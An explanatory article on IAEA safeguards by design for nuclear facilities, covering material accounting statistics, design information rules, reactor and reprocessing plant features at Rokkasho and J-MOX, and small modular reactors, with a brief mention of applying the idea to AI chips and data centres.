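# Designing nuclear facilities for safeguards, security and safety from the start, and whether AI chips and data centres could be designed the same way

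## What safety, security and safeguards each require of a nuclear facility

A civil nuclear facility makes, uses, processes or stores nuclear material. Examples are a power reactor, an enrichment plant, a fuel factory, a reprocessing plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel, and a storage site. Its designers must meet three sets of requirements. Safety measures prevent accidents and limit their radiological consequences. Security measures, also called physical protection, guard against theft of nuclear material and sabotage by people acting without the State's authority. Safeguards are the measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, uses to verify independently that a State does not divert nuclear material or misuse facilities for weapons.

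Engineers can provide for safety, security and safeguards in the first drawings, or add some of them later, usually at greater cost. Safeguards by design means considering IAEA safeguards at every stage, from the first concept on. 3S by design means designing for safety, security and safeguards together, so that none undermines another. Some AI governance researchers now ask whether engineers could design chips and data centres for verification and protection in a similar way.

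### Accident, attacker, host State

Safety, security and safeguards are easy to confuse, and German and Spanish each use a single everyday word for the first two. The clearest way to distinguish the three is by where the harm would come from.

Safety deals with pump failures, operator mistakes, earthquakes and similar events, rather than deliberate acts. A reactor's designers must control the chain reaction, remove the heat that radioactive decay continues to produce after shutdown, and hold the radioactive material inside its barriers. They rely heavily on redundancy, such as a second pump on a separate power supply. They can also reason with probabilities, because nobody chooses these events to exploit the plant's weaknesses.

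Security must protect a facility from thieves and saboteurs, some of whom may work there. They can choose when to act and look for the weakest point of entry. The usual approach is to detect intruders early, slow them down with barriers, and have guards reach them before they finish. Each State describes the attackers its facilities must withstand in a document called the design basis threat.

Safeguards reverse this arrangement because the possible adversary is the host State. The State licenses or owns the operator, has authority over the guards, and can order doors opened or records rewritten, so physical barriers cannot stop it. The IAEA has no force to stop a diversion either. It can detect and report one, and it hopes to do so early enough for other governments to act. The risk of early detection is also supposed to deter the State from trying.

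For safety, a reactor's spent-fuel pool needs water, cooling, and racks that hold the fuel assemblies in an arrangement that prevents a chain reaction. For security, it needs walls, controlled doors and a guard force nearby. For safeguards, it needs a camera under the IAEA's control, with a clear view of the pool and of the routes by which a fuel cask could leave. The plant's own security cameras cannot serve this purpose, even if they point the same way, because the people who run them answer to the operator and the State.

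### What States have agreed to

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon States: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party undertakes not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. That agreement covers all nuclear material in the State's peaceful nuclear activities, including material the State has failed to declare.

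The *IAEA Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists three objectives for the IAEA under such an agreement: to detect diversion of declared material, to detect undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and to detect undeclared material or activities anywhere in the State. The glossary's example of the second, misuse of a declared plant, is irradiating undeclared uranium in a safeguarded reactor to make plutonium. The agreement deliberately leaves one gap, which lets a State take material out of safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine propulsion, after making an arrangement with the IAEA.

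For about two decades, inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared sites. The IAEA changed this approach in the 1990s, after undeclared material and activities were discovered in some States with comprehensive agreements, most famously Iraq. In 1997 its Board of Governors approved the Model Additional Protocol. A State that brings an Additional Protocol into force reports on more of its nuclear activities, including uranium mines, and gives inspectors wider access. If the IAEA then finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the State remains in peaceful use. The comprehensive agreement matters more to a plant designer, however, because it establishes the routine inspections and the duty to supply design information.

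The nuclear-weapon States have far fewer safeguards obligations, because the NPT does not require them to accept safeguards. Each has concluded a voluntary offer agreement, partly to allay concern that inspections would put other States' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage, according to the IAEA glossary. The State lists eligible civil facilities and the IAEA selects from the list. The agency's annual conclusion for these five States covers only material at the selected facilities, according to elbalad.news' *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Arabic-language account of the IAEA's safeguards report for 2025. A reactor in the United States or China may therefore run for its whole life without an IAEA inspection, while the same model needs full verification as soon as its vendor sells it to a State with a comprehensive agreement. India and Pakistan, which are outside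 the NPT, accept safeguards only on specified items and facilities.

### Amounts and deadlines

The IAEA plans its safeguards work around the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making one nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. The figure allows for losses in processing. The agency also sets a timeliness goal, the time within which it aims to detect a diversion of that amount. The goal is shorter for material that a State could use in a weapon with little further processing.

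| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | one month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | three months |
| Fresh high-enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | one month |
| Low-enriched uranium (below 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | one year |

These amounts are equivalent to only a few fuel assemblies. A spent fuel assembly from a large pressurised-water reactor contains roughly 4 to 5 kg of plutonium, so two assemblies hold about one significant quantity. Fresh fuel enriched to 4.5% contains 75 kg of uranium-235 in about 1.7 tonnes of uranium, or nearly four assemblies.

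### Counting and measuring

An item facility keeps its nuclear material in sealed units that can be counted. Most power reactors are item facilities. Fuel arrives in assemblies with serial numbers, goes into the core and then moves to a storage pool, and nobody at the plant opens the assemblies. Inspectors count them, read the serial numbers and use instruments to confirm that a sample are real fuel and not dummies.

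Enrichment plants, fuel factories and reprocessing plants are bulk facilities, which handle their material loose, as gas, powder or solution. Plutonium solution in a tank cannot be counted item by item, so someone has to measure its volume and concentration, and every measurement has a small error.

The bookkeeping is the same for both. The IAEA and the State divide a plant into material balance areas, zones with boundaries at which the operator can determine everything that enters and leaves. A reactor may be a single area, while a bulk plant often has several, with the process line separate from the stores on either side of it. At intervals, commonly once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory and closes the balance. What remains is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

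MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

The first three terms give the amount that should be present according to the books, and the last is the amount the operator measures. At an item facility, MUF should be zero, and any other result means a missing item or a mistaken record. At a bulk facility, it is almost never zero, even when everyone is honest, because measurements have errors and some material clings to pipes, filters and the insides of vessels. It can also be negative.

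Here is an example with invented numbers. A plant opens the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 795 kg, and measures 122.6 kg at the end. The books lead one to expect 125 kg, so MUF is 2.4 kg. Whether that is worrying depends on the errors. Suppose the standard error is 0.5% on each inventory and 0.3% on the year's receipts and on its shipments, and that the errors are independent. They come to about 0.6, 0.6, 2.4 and 2.4 kg, and independent errors combine as squares:

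√(0.6² + 0.6² + 2.4² + 2.4²) ≈ 3.5 kg

A MUF of 2.4 kg is thus within the range of measurement error, so it neither indicates diversion nor rules it out. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they must set the alarm threshold at 1.645 standard errors, or about 5.8 kg. A State that removed one significant quantity, 8 kg, would then have only about a 75% chance of triggering the alarm. The loss would have to reach 11.5 kg for a 95% chance of detection.

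The percentages matter less than the size of the plant. If receipts and shipments were ten times larger and nothing else changed, the combined error would grow to about 34 kg. An 8 kg loss would then trigger the alarm about 8% of the time, barely above the 5% false alarm rate.

Closing the balance every month helps detect a sudden theft by the State. In the smaller plant, one month's throughput adds so little error that the total error falls to about 0.9 kg, so 8 missing kilograms would stand out at once. But 8 kg removed in twelve equal monthly portions is only 0.67 kg a month, which is below the error. Frequent closings also reduce production if the staff must halt the line and clear it out, so it helps if the process lets them measure material in place.

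This calculation relies on the operator's figures, which the IAEA cannot accept without checking. Its inspectors reweigh containers, take samples for laboratory analysis, compare the results with the records and check the operator's measuring system. The facility therefore needs a place where they can take samples.

### Seals, cameras and continuity of knowledge

Once inspectors have verified a container of material, it may sit untouched for years. Measuring it again at every visit would be wasteful, so the IAEA relies instead on containment and surveillance. Containment means physical barriers such as a wall, a tank or a cask, with seals on the openings. Surveillance mostly means cameras. Radiation detectors and other instruments add to the record, and running them with no inspector present is called unattended monitoring.

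An IAEA seal is meant to make its removal very hard to hide. Unlike a lock, which is a security measure, it isn't there to keep people out, and anyone with a pair of cutters can remove it.

Together these devices preserve continuity of knowledge, the unbroken assurance that nobody has altered or moved verified material. A failed lamp or a crane parked in front of a camera may break that continuity, and inspectors must then verify the material again. This is tedious for drums in a store but can be very difficult for spent fuel in a closed, heavily shielded storage cask, so the IAEA prefers to use two independent systems on such material.

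Continuity also depends on inspectors having access to facilities, which no arrangement of cameras can replace. In July 2025, after military attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities, the IAEA wrote to remind Iran's government of the one-month goal for high-enriched uranium (IAEA, 2025). In September 2026 the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told its General Conference that inspectors had done no field verification in Iran for more than six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant in June, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*.

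### Concrete, cable routes and floor plans

Inspectors bring some of this equipment with them, but the facility has to be designed to accommodate it. A camera needs a mounting point, steady light, reliable power and a line of sight that no machinery installed later will block. Its data cable needs a path through walls that may also serve as fire barriers or radiation shields. A seal needs a lid with somewhere to attach it. A detector needs floor space, preferably away from other sources of radiation, and a sampling point needs a branch in a pipe that will be too radioactive to cut into once the plant has started. The floor plan matters too, because the IAEA has to watch every opening large enough for a fuel cask. A hall with two such openings is easier to verify than a hall with five.

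These requirements are easy to meet on paper but can be hard to meet after construction, and cost is only part of the difficulty. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Nuclear Reactors* (2014) raises the question of whether a safeguards retrofit would affect the licence of a plant that the regulator has already approved. For example, making a new hole in a containment wall for a safeguards cable is also a safety matter. Whitlock (2024) lists fewer retrofits among the main benefits of considering safeguards early in design, along with easier use of unattended monitoring and of remote data transmission, which sends readings to the IAEA without a visit. Madden (2026), who evaluates safeguards at the IAEA, argues in *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role* that designers should build safeguards into the system rather than around it afterwards.

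The IAEA has its own reasons to want this. According to elbalad.news' account of the agency's safeguards report, in 2025 it applied safeguards for 190 States and carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations. It reached conclusions for 179 of those States. The other 11 still had an old form of the protocol for States with little or no nuclear material, which restricts inspection too much for the agency to reach a conclusion. Of the 138 States with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, 75 received the broader conclusion. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) describes a video at the agency's November 2026 symposium that put the year's equipment at nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals.

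For 2024, the IAEA reported more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 locations. The number of locations has since risen but the number of verifications has not, though lost access in Iran may explain part of that. The average is about two verifications per location per year. For the rest of the year, the IAEA depends largely on instruments, seals and whatever the building allows them to record.

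## How safeguards by design works, from first concept to decommissioning

Under safeguards by design, the designer, the future operator, the State's safeguards authority and the IAEA start discussing verification while the plant is still a concept and continue until it is dismantled. No treaty requires the early discussions, and the State's legal duty to give the IAEA design information begins only with the decision to build.

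### Eight volumes of advice

The IAEA was advising designers before it began the current guidance series. In 1998, for example, it published a report on design measures for future water-cooled reactors. The series itself began with the IAEA's *International Safeguards in Nuclear Facility Design and Construction* (2013), a 22-page introduction for vendors and designers. The reactor volume followed in 2014. The IAEA then covered fuel fabrication and uranium conversion in 2017, long-term spent fuel management in 2018, and enrichment and reprocessing in 2019. (Conversion plants turn uranium concentrate into the chemical forms that enrichment plants and fuel factories use.)

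The eighth and most recent volume is the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Radioactive Waste Management Programmes* (2025). Waste is unusual because the IAEA can end safeguards on it if the nuclear material is too dilute to be useful or cannot practicably be recovered. *Basic Principles of Safeguards by Design* (Whitlock, 2025) describes a hypothetical fuel factory whose operator wants to decommission an old processing building. The operator plans the work around the safety requirements, then learns that the waste would contain too much uranium for the IAEA to end safeguards on it. Because the work has not begun, the operator can still change the process to lower the concentration. If the waste were already in drums, the operator would have to treat it again or keep it under inspection.

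The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Uranium Conversion Plants* states that its guidance has no legal status and introduces no new requirements. The same is true of the reactor volume. In a State with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, however, a plant still comes under safeguards even if its designer ignored the guidance.

A State can make parts of the advice binding by writing them into its regulations, and a buyer can do so by including safeguards in a bid specification. In another of Whitlock's examples, a power plant operator includes them when ordering a dry store for spent fuel. The winning supplier offers a design on which inspectors can easily attach, check and replace seals, including one that shows whether anyone has moved the container.

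The IAEA plans safeguards for each State as a whole, so two similar reactors in different States may need different measures. Safeguards therefore have no equivalent of the safety codes engineers are used to, and the IAEA sets no standard number of cameras for a reactor. It tells designers what its instruments need and lets them decide how to provide it.

### Modified Code 3.1

A comprehensive safeguards agreement requires the State to supply design information on a new facility as early as possible before nuclear material arrives. The exact deadline is in Code 3.1 of the subsidiary arrangements, a more technical document that the IAEA agrees with each State. The original 1976 version of Code 3.1 normally gave a State until 180 days before the first nuclear material reached the plant.

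In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's undeclared programme, the IAEA's Board of Governors set an earlier deadline for submitting design information. Under modified Code 3.1, the State must submit preliminary information as soon as it decides to build a facility or authorise its construction, whichever comes first. The information becomes more detailed as the work proceeds. The State must also report changes to existing facilities when it decides to make them.

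The difference can amount to many years, because reactor projects have often taken a decade or longer. Under the old rule, the IAEA might have seen the drawings only after the concrete had set, and a State could keep a site secret for most of its construction. Iran accepted the modified code in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it was returning to the earlier version. In 2009 it disclosed an enrichment plant already under construction at Fordow, near Qom, and argued that the 180-day rule applied. The IAEA held that a State cannot change the arrangement on its own.

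The State supplies the information on a standard form, the design information questionnaire. For a reactor, the form covers the thermal and electrical output, the enrichment and weight of the fuel, the number of assemblies in the core, and how often the operator refuels. It also covers floor plans, storage capacities, fuel routes, descriptions of transport casks, and whether staff can exchange individual rods within an assembly. The IAEA uses the answers to choose where to measure material and place cameras, and to plan its checks of the building.

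Even the modified deadline comes late for a designer. Whitlock, Newton and Lee point out in *Safeguards by design* that adding seals and cameras after a decision to build typically means retrofitting them into an existing design. The voluntary discussions are meant to take place before that decision. They usually do not count as a formal declaration of the design, so the parties can discuss a plant that may never have a buyer.

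### Decisions at each stage

The IAEA divides a reactor project into conceptual design, basic design, final design, construction, operation and decommissioning.

At the conceptual stage, the IAEA can tell the designer which activities it will need to watch, even though nobody can yet say exactly where a camera will go. The designer can take those activities into account when deciding where the fuel pool will be and how fuel will travel to it. The IAEA can also look at the planned operations and suggest safeguards measures.

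A familiar reactor needs little analysis at this point, because the IAEA already knows how to verify it. For a new design, the IAEA reproduces a list of yes-or-no questions, developed at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, that the designer uses to compare the plant with one that has an established safeguards approach. The questions include whether the new layout removes a barrier that would have stopped material from leaving, whether the process uses a substance that could be substituted for missing material, and whether commercial secrecy would keep inspectors away from some of the equipment. A "yes" identifies something to discuss with the IAEA and does not rule the design out.

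During basic design, the IAEA can draw provisional boundaries for the material balance areas. The designer checks that the instruments will have enough space, electrical power and cabling, and the parties can analyse whether any route remains for removing material unobserved. By final design, the dimensions are known, so the parties can decide where to put the equipment, confirm that it will work there, and prepare the questionnaire.

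Construction rarely follows the drawings exactly. A contractor may move a pipe into a camera's line of sight, so someone has to review changes for their effect on safeguards. The IAEA recommends that the project manager keep a safeguards dossier, a single set of documents open to all parties, because staff are likely to change during a long project.

Inspectors can test much of the equipment before any nuclear material is on site. They should certify it before the first fuel arrives, and can then use that fuel to calibrate it.

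### Through a light water reactor

Most of the world's power reactors are light water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and slow its neutrons. Their operators shut them down to refuel. The IAEA's simplified plan of such a plant has seven key measurement points, where inspectors can check the material. Three are the fresh fuel store, the core and the spent fuel pool, where fuel stays. The other four are transfers into the plant, from the store to the core, from the core to the pool, and out of the plant.

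Fresh fuel usually arrives in transport containers under an IAEA seal. The containers may have to wait in the receiving area, perhaps in view of a camera, until an inspector can cut the seals. The operator's staff then move the assemblies into the fresh fuel store while the inspector counts and identifies them. The process is easier to monitor if the receiving area has few entrances.

Fresh uranium fuel gives off little radiation, so inspectors can work close to it. They need enough space and light between the assemblies to read the identifiers and use portable instruments. If the identifiers face a wall, a crane has to move each assembly first. It also helps if inspectors can seal the assemblies in groups as the store fills, without disturbing fuel they have already verified.

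Once the fuel is in the core, inspectors cannot see it until the next refuelling, typically 12 to 18 months later. They usually seal the core indirectly, for example by running a wire through fittings on the missile shield, a heavy slab above the reactor vessel, so that nobody can lift the slab without breaking the wire. The designer has to provide fittings that nobody can detach while the wire is intact, and put them where inspectors can reach them and routine work won't damage them.

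Refuelling opens the core and moves a lot of fuel in a short time. Inspectors may install a temporary second camera in case the first fails. They need clear water and underwater lamps to count the assemblies and read their identifiers in the open vessel. The spent assemblies then pass through a water-filled canal to the pool. If the canal has a gate that inspectors can seal, they can tell whether anyone opened it between refuellings. A position indicator on the refuelling machine shows them which assembly it is handling.

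The pool camera needs a view that the fuel-handling crane will not block. The designer should also plan the fuel routes so that moving fuel looks different from moving anything else. An inspector reviewing months of images has to explain every ambiguous movement, and unrelated traffic near the pool adds to that work.

Inspectors identify and measure spent fuel assemblies during loading for removal, then seal the closed cask, which stays on camera until it leaves the site.

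The instruments also need support throughout the plant. The IAEA asks for uninterruptible power, with a battery, diesel or gas turbine backup for unattended systems, and for cable openings built in from the start. It would like a single room for its electronics, with controlled access, some spare space, and protection from heat, damp and dust. It also recommends labelling its equipment, including power supplies and switches, in English and the operator's language, so that nobody turns off a camera by mistake.

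### From a diversion scenario to a choice of lamp

Many of these features come from asking how the State might remove material and hide its absence. Suppose it takes several spent fuel assemblies from the pool and replaces them with steel dummies. The number of items in the racks still matches the records, so counting alone will not reveal the loss. Inspectors need a way to tell spent fuel from steel without lifting every item out of the water.

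One method relies on Cerenkov light, a faint blue and ultraviolet glow produced when radiation from spent fuel sets electrons moving through the water faster than light travels in water. An inspector on a bridge above the pool looks for this glow with a viewing device. The inspector has to be directly above each assembly to see down through the fuel.

This leads to a series of choices for the designer:

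- Racks in a single layer, with no overhang, allow a view of every assembly from above.
- The bridge must reach all the positions and have room for the inspector and the instrument.
- The water must be clear in ultraviolet as well as visible light.
- Returning cooling water should not stir up currents of warm water above the fuel, because these distort the view.
- The lamps must not give off light in the part of the spectrum that the viewing device uses.

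A lamp with the wrong spectrum could meet every safety and security requirement and still make it harder for inspectors to detect missing plutonium. Specifying a different lamp before purchase costs little, but someone on the design team has to know about the problem.

The glow is weaker in fuel that has cooled for many years or spent little time in the reactor, so the designer may need to provide a way to raise such assemblies for another measurement. Inspectors also use this check mainly to find items missing all or most of their material, because if the State removed only a few rods from an assembly, the rest would still glow. Some plants have equipment for replacing defective rods, which makes it easier to remove a few. The designer can restrict rod replacement to one location and have IAEA instruments monitor the routes in and out.

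A State could misuse the reactor to irradiate undeclared uranium, which calls for different precautions. It might alter the reactor so that workers can insert and remove the uranium unseen. Seals, cameras and power monitoring help to detect such misuse, but inspectors also need to know that the building has no hidden access to the core.

### Comparing the building with the drawings

Inspectors therefore check the design information on site, which is called design information verification. They can begin early in construction. According to the IAEA, they can inspect and photograph the concrete moulds before workers fill them. An extra duct or passage in a thick wall is far harder to detect once the concrete is in place.

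On later visits, inspectors walk through the plant with detailed plans and look for anything the plans do not show. They also verify the plant's maximum capacity, because equipment that can handle more material than the State has declared could be used for undeclared work. The State must update the information whenever it makes a relevant change, so these checks continue throughout the plant's life.

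Early in the project, the designer can help the IAEA list the equipment that the State would need to operate the plant at all. This list differs from the list of equipment essential for safety, which includes some emergency systems that a reactor can run without, though no regulator would allow it.

The list becomes important again when the plant closes. For safeguards purposes, a reactor is decommissioned only when inspectors have confirmed that all the nuclear material has gone and that the operator has removed or disabled the essential equipment. Until then, the IAEA treats the plant as available for use, even if it has shut down. A designer who plans for this stage, perhaps sixty years ahead, makes the equipment easy to find and its removal easy to verify.

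### Small modular reactors

A small modular reactor (SMR) produces up to about 300 MWe per unit and is meant to be built largely in factories. Whitlock and colleagues count almost a hundred SMR designs under development. In the past, the IAEA could usually adapt its safeguards approach from a similar plant, and it had years to do so during construction. Many SMRs use unfamiliar fuel or arrangements, and their developers hope to build them quickly.

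The IAEA has no direct channel to the developers. Most are competing private companies, so an invitation to one could look like favouritism. Many are also in nuclear-weapon States, where designers tend to know little about safeguards.

In 2018 the IAEA began to address this through its Member State Support Programmes, under which governments contribute money and expertise to safeguards work. A State and a designer can volunteer to join a task on safeguards by design for SMRs. The designer and IAEA staff then write an internal technical report on what the agency would need for a sound and cost-effective approach to safeguarding the reactor. They may also identify design changes to make or new instruments to develop. The report gives inspectors a starting point if a State later declares that it will build the reactor.

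Whitlock and colleagues list nine countries' support programmes in the task: Belgium, Canada, China, Finland, France, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The designs include floating plants, molten salt reactors and reactors fuelled with pebbles. To reassure companies about trade secrets, the IAEA keeps the data on its secure internal network, limits who attends meetings and, if necessary, destroys the data at the end. But the work has gone more slowly than expected, largely because companies have other priorities.

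World Nuclear News' *South Korea to submit safeguards report for SMR design* reports that South Korea was the first to produce a report, and that ten States were supporting the task by then. The report covers SMART100, a pressurised water reactor of about 110 MWe from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI). South Korea's regulator had approved the standard design in 2024. KAERI said it planned to submit the report later in the year, but the IAEA's task officer welcomed it as already submitted and said his staff would begin to finalise it.

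The IAEA does not license reactors, and it will decide how to safeguard a SMART100 only when a State plans to build one. KAERI therefore overstates what the report can provide when it presents SMART100 as the first SMR with international recognition for both safety and safeguards. The first report took at least six years from the start of the task, even though inspectors know this family of reactors well, so that timeline is weak evidence of how quickly the task could be done for molten salt or pebble fuel.

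The IAEA discussed safeguards by design again at its safeguards symposium in Vienna in November 2026. *Symposium on International Safeguards 2026 / Scientific Programme* (2026) included sessions on novel reactors and on engaging industry early in design. Madden had also announced a training day on safeguards for new reactor designs. Xinhua reported that Massimo Aparo, who heads the IAEA's Department of Safeguards, told the opening session that the agency was working more closely with industry and regulators on design than it had been at the time of the previous symposium in 2022.

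National regulators may have more influence over designers than the IAEA does, because a company needs their approval to build. Whitlock and colleagues note that companies often hesitate to do what their regulator has neither required nor encouraged, and that only some regulators consider safeguards in pre-licensing reviews. At the symposium, the United Arab Emirates' regulator described an inspection framework covering safety, security and safeguards together, according to WAM's *UAE reinforces commitment to nuclear non-proliferation at IAEA Safeguards Symposium* (2026). Neither WAM nor Xinhua reported any new obligation on designers.

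## What happened at plants where verification was designed in

Engineers were designing plants for verification long before the IAEA began its guidance series. The largest of these is the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant in northern Japan, where workers will cut up spent fuel, dissolve it in acid and separate out the plutonium and uranium. It has a capacity of 800 tonnes of fuel a year. The IAEA had learned to safeguard reprocessing mainly at Karlsruhe in Germany, which handled about 30 tonnes a year, and at Tokai in Japan, which handled about 100.

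### Early talks about a fixed design

The safeguards talks on Rokkasho began in 1988, according to *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2019), a paper from the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), and the American arm of the French company Orano. An international forum called LASCAR (Large Scale Reprocessing) started work the same year, and Japan provided much of the funding. More than 50 specialists from France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Commission and the IAEA took part. By 1992 they had recommended frequent accounting of nuclear material while the plant runs, unattended instruments, and an on-site laboratory for inspectors. They also accepted that inspectors might share some instruments with the operator to save money and space.

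The IAEA had limited influence on the design, although the talks began five years before construction started in 1993. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) reports that the agency received preliminary design information very early, but the operator's contracts made changes very difficult and the IAEA could not yet say in detail what it needed. The plant uses the same technology as La Hague in France (World Nuclear News, *Further two-year delay to Japanese MOX plant*). In Cohen's interview *Safeguards for Reprocessing*, Shirley Johnson, who worked on the project at the IAEA, describes the French design as "pretty much cast in stone".

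The safeguards team could still ask for instruments. Johnson says that those for on-line monitoring of volume, flow and concentration had to be installed during construction, because nobody could have added them later. The process tanks stand in concrete cells that become far too radioactive for people to enter.

A common way to measure the liquid in such a tank is to let air bubble slowly out of two tubes that end at different depths. The pressure needed to push the air out depends on the weight of the liquid above the opening, so the difference between the two pressures gives the density:

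density = (p₁ − p₂) / (g × d)

Here p₁ is the pressure at the lower opening, p₂ the pressure at the upper one, g the acceleration due to gravity and d the vertical distance between the openings. The density and p₁ together give the depth of the liquid. A calibration curve, made by adding known volumes to the tank, converts depth into volume. The IAEA decided that slightly fewer than 100 of the plant's hundreds of vessels mattered for safeguards. Its inspectors followed at least one calibration run on the more important of these and three on the most important.

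Taking continuous readings like these is called solution monitoring. When a batch leaves one tank, the same volume should arrive in the next. The readings do not show how much plutonium the liquid contains, so inspectors also need samples, which they analyse in the on-site laboratory that the IAEA shares with Japan's inspectorate. This laboratory gives results sooner than the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna, can work with larger samples, and returns its waste to the plant.

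The operator makes the first accurate measurement of the dissolved fuel in the input accountability tank. The Japanese side built and tested an exact copy of this tank at another site first, but that did not prevent a serious mistake in the real one. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) reports that tests of the real tank showed air collecting under the sheaths that held the measuring tubes steady, which made the pressure readings wrong. JNFL had to cut the sheaths away, at great cost, and could do so because no spent fuel had yet been through the tank.

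The IAEA also started work on its data system much too late. As a result, JNFL had to change the format of its declarations, and the parties had to change how they transmitted data.

Sharing instruments proved expensive as well. The IAEA can rely on a shared detector only if it can show that the signal is genuine and that neither the operator nor the State can use the data to adjust what they declare. Most of the shared systems at Rokkasho originally had little or no such protection, so the project had to add it later. Ehinger and Johnson now recommend that the operator, the State and the IAEA each have their own instruments wherever possible. The JNFL and Orano paper is more favourable to sharing, which JNFL adopted partly to reduce the cost of installation and maintenance. The two accounts are compatible, since the money saved on hardware by sharing can then be spent on authentication.

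The completed system has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 cameras. Johnson says that Japan's government paid about 60% of the cost of the safeguards project, and that the computer system would replace four or five inspectors when the plant is fully operating. But she and Ehinger think there are too many cameras, because reviewing the images takes inspectors so much time.

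### Ten significant quantities inside the error

However the tanks and cameras are arranged, plutonium measurements still have some error. If the plant processes 800 tonnes of fuel a year and the fuel is about 1% plutonium, it handles about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA's glossary gives 1% as the expected standard error in a plutonium balance at a reprocessing plant, which here is about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

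The amount that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. For a 95% chance of detection with a 5% false alarm rate, the loss must reach 3.29 standard errors:

3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

This is about 33 significant quantities. If a State removed just one (8 kg), the alarm would go off about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if nothing were missing.

The 8 tonnes is a rounded figure. *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (Takubo and von Hippel, 2023) cites the Japanese utilities' forecast of 6.6 tonnes a year at full capacity. With that figure, the standard error falls to 66 kg and the smallest reliably detectable loss to about 217 kg, or 27 significant quantities, which hardly changes the argument.

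Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a similar calculation in 1990 for the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington. He calculated that Rokkasho's annual balance could reliably reveal a loss of plutonium only if the loss was well over 200 kg, or about thirty significant quantities. Greenpeace's *Planning for failure* (2004) concluded that the plant's safeguards would be unable to detect the diversion or theft of large quantities of plutonium each year.

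The designers of those safeguards accept the statistics. LASCAR's members recognised that the available measurements could not detect the diversion of one significant quantity in time. Johnson and Ehinger explain that process monitoring therefore became the "center piece" of the approach. The two sides disagree about how much the additional measures achieve.

One of these measures is near-real-time accounting, in which the operator estimates the plutonium in the process at frequent intervals without stopping the plant, and inspectors verify the estimate about three times a month. If 8 tonnes of plutonium passed through evenly over a year, each of the 36 periods between verifications would involve about 222 kg, and a 1% error would be 2.2 kg. A sudden loss of 8 kg would then be conspicuous, provided the operator also knew accurately how much plutonium was in the pipes, evaporators and separation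 columns. JNFL built scale models of the columns and the evaporator to work out how much they hold.

A slow diversion is still hard to find. If 8 kg is taken in 36 equal portions, one per period, each portion is only a tenth of the measurement error for that period. Adding up the periods may not help, because a slightly miscalibrated tank gives an error in the same direction every time, so the errors accumulate along with the losses.

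Process monitoring also makes the State's task harder. Besides hiding a loss within the accounting error, the State has to get the material out of the process and explain or conceal any unusual movement of liquid. It may have to falsify readings from several instruments so that they still agree. At Karlsruhe, inspectors copied readings by hand from the chart recorders of 25 tanks. The data came from the operator, but Ehinger and Johnson argue that coordinating a false record across so many charts would have taken great effort.

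This is a good reply to the claim that safeguards at Rokkasho are useless, but it does not show that they would detect a missing 8 kg. Johnson and Ehinger give no detection probability for the combined system, and the system's value depends partly on whether inspectors know every route out of the process. Inspectors could not verify every relevant design feature during construction, so they checked the most important ones fully and others at random. Miller's figure is therefore a fair measure of the annual balance but not of the whole system, for which there is no comparable figure.

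Operating experience cannot yet settle the matter, because Rokkasho has never entered commercial operation. Safeguards began there on 31 March 2006, at the start of trial runs with spent fuel. The plant was originally due to be completed in 1997. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) reports that JNFL had postponed completion 27 times by May 2026. The target was then the end of March 2027, but the governor of Aomori, the prefecture where the plant stands, said it would "definitely be delayed" again. International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) summarises JNFL's operating plan, under which the plant would separate its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the second half of fiscal 2027. In fiscal 2030, it would still process only 400 tonnes of fuel, half its capacity.

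### Shared instruments at J-MOX

JNFL is building a fuel factory, J-MOX, on the same site. It will turn powder from the reprocessing plant into mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, which contains plutonium and uranium. Machines will do most of the work and the plutonium will move through closed glove boxes, so inspectors will not be able to walk along the line and count the material.

The IAEA set up a project for J-MOX in 2005, when it received the first design information, and drafted a safeguards approach in 2006. Construction did not begin until October 2010. *J-MOX Project*, by Chew, Emmer and colleagues, describes plans for more than 20 unattended measuring systems and more than 50 cameras. This equipment will send data to a central server, where software will track the material through the plant. The IAEA, Japan's safeguards office and JNFL each own and maintain part of the equipment.

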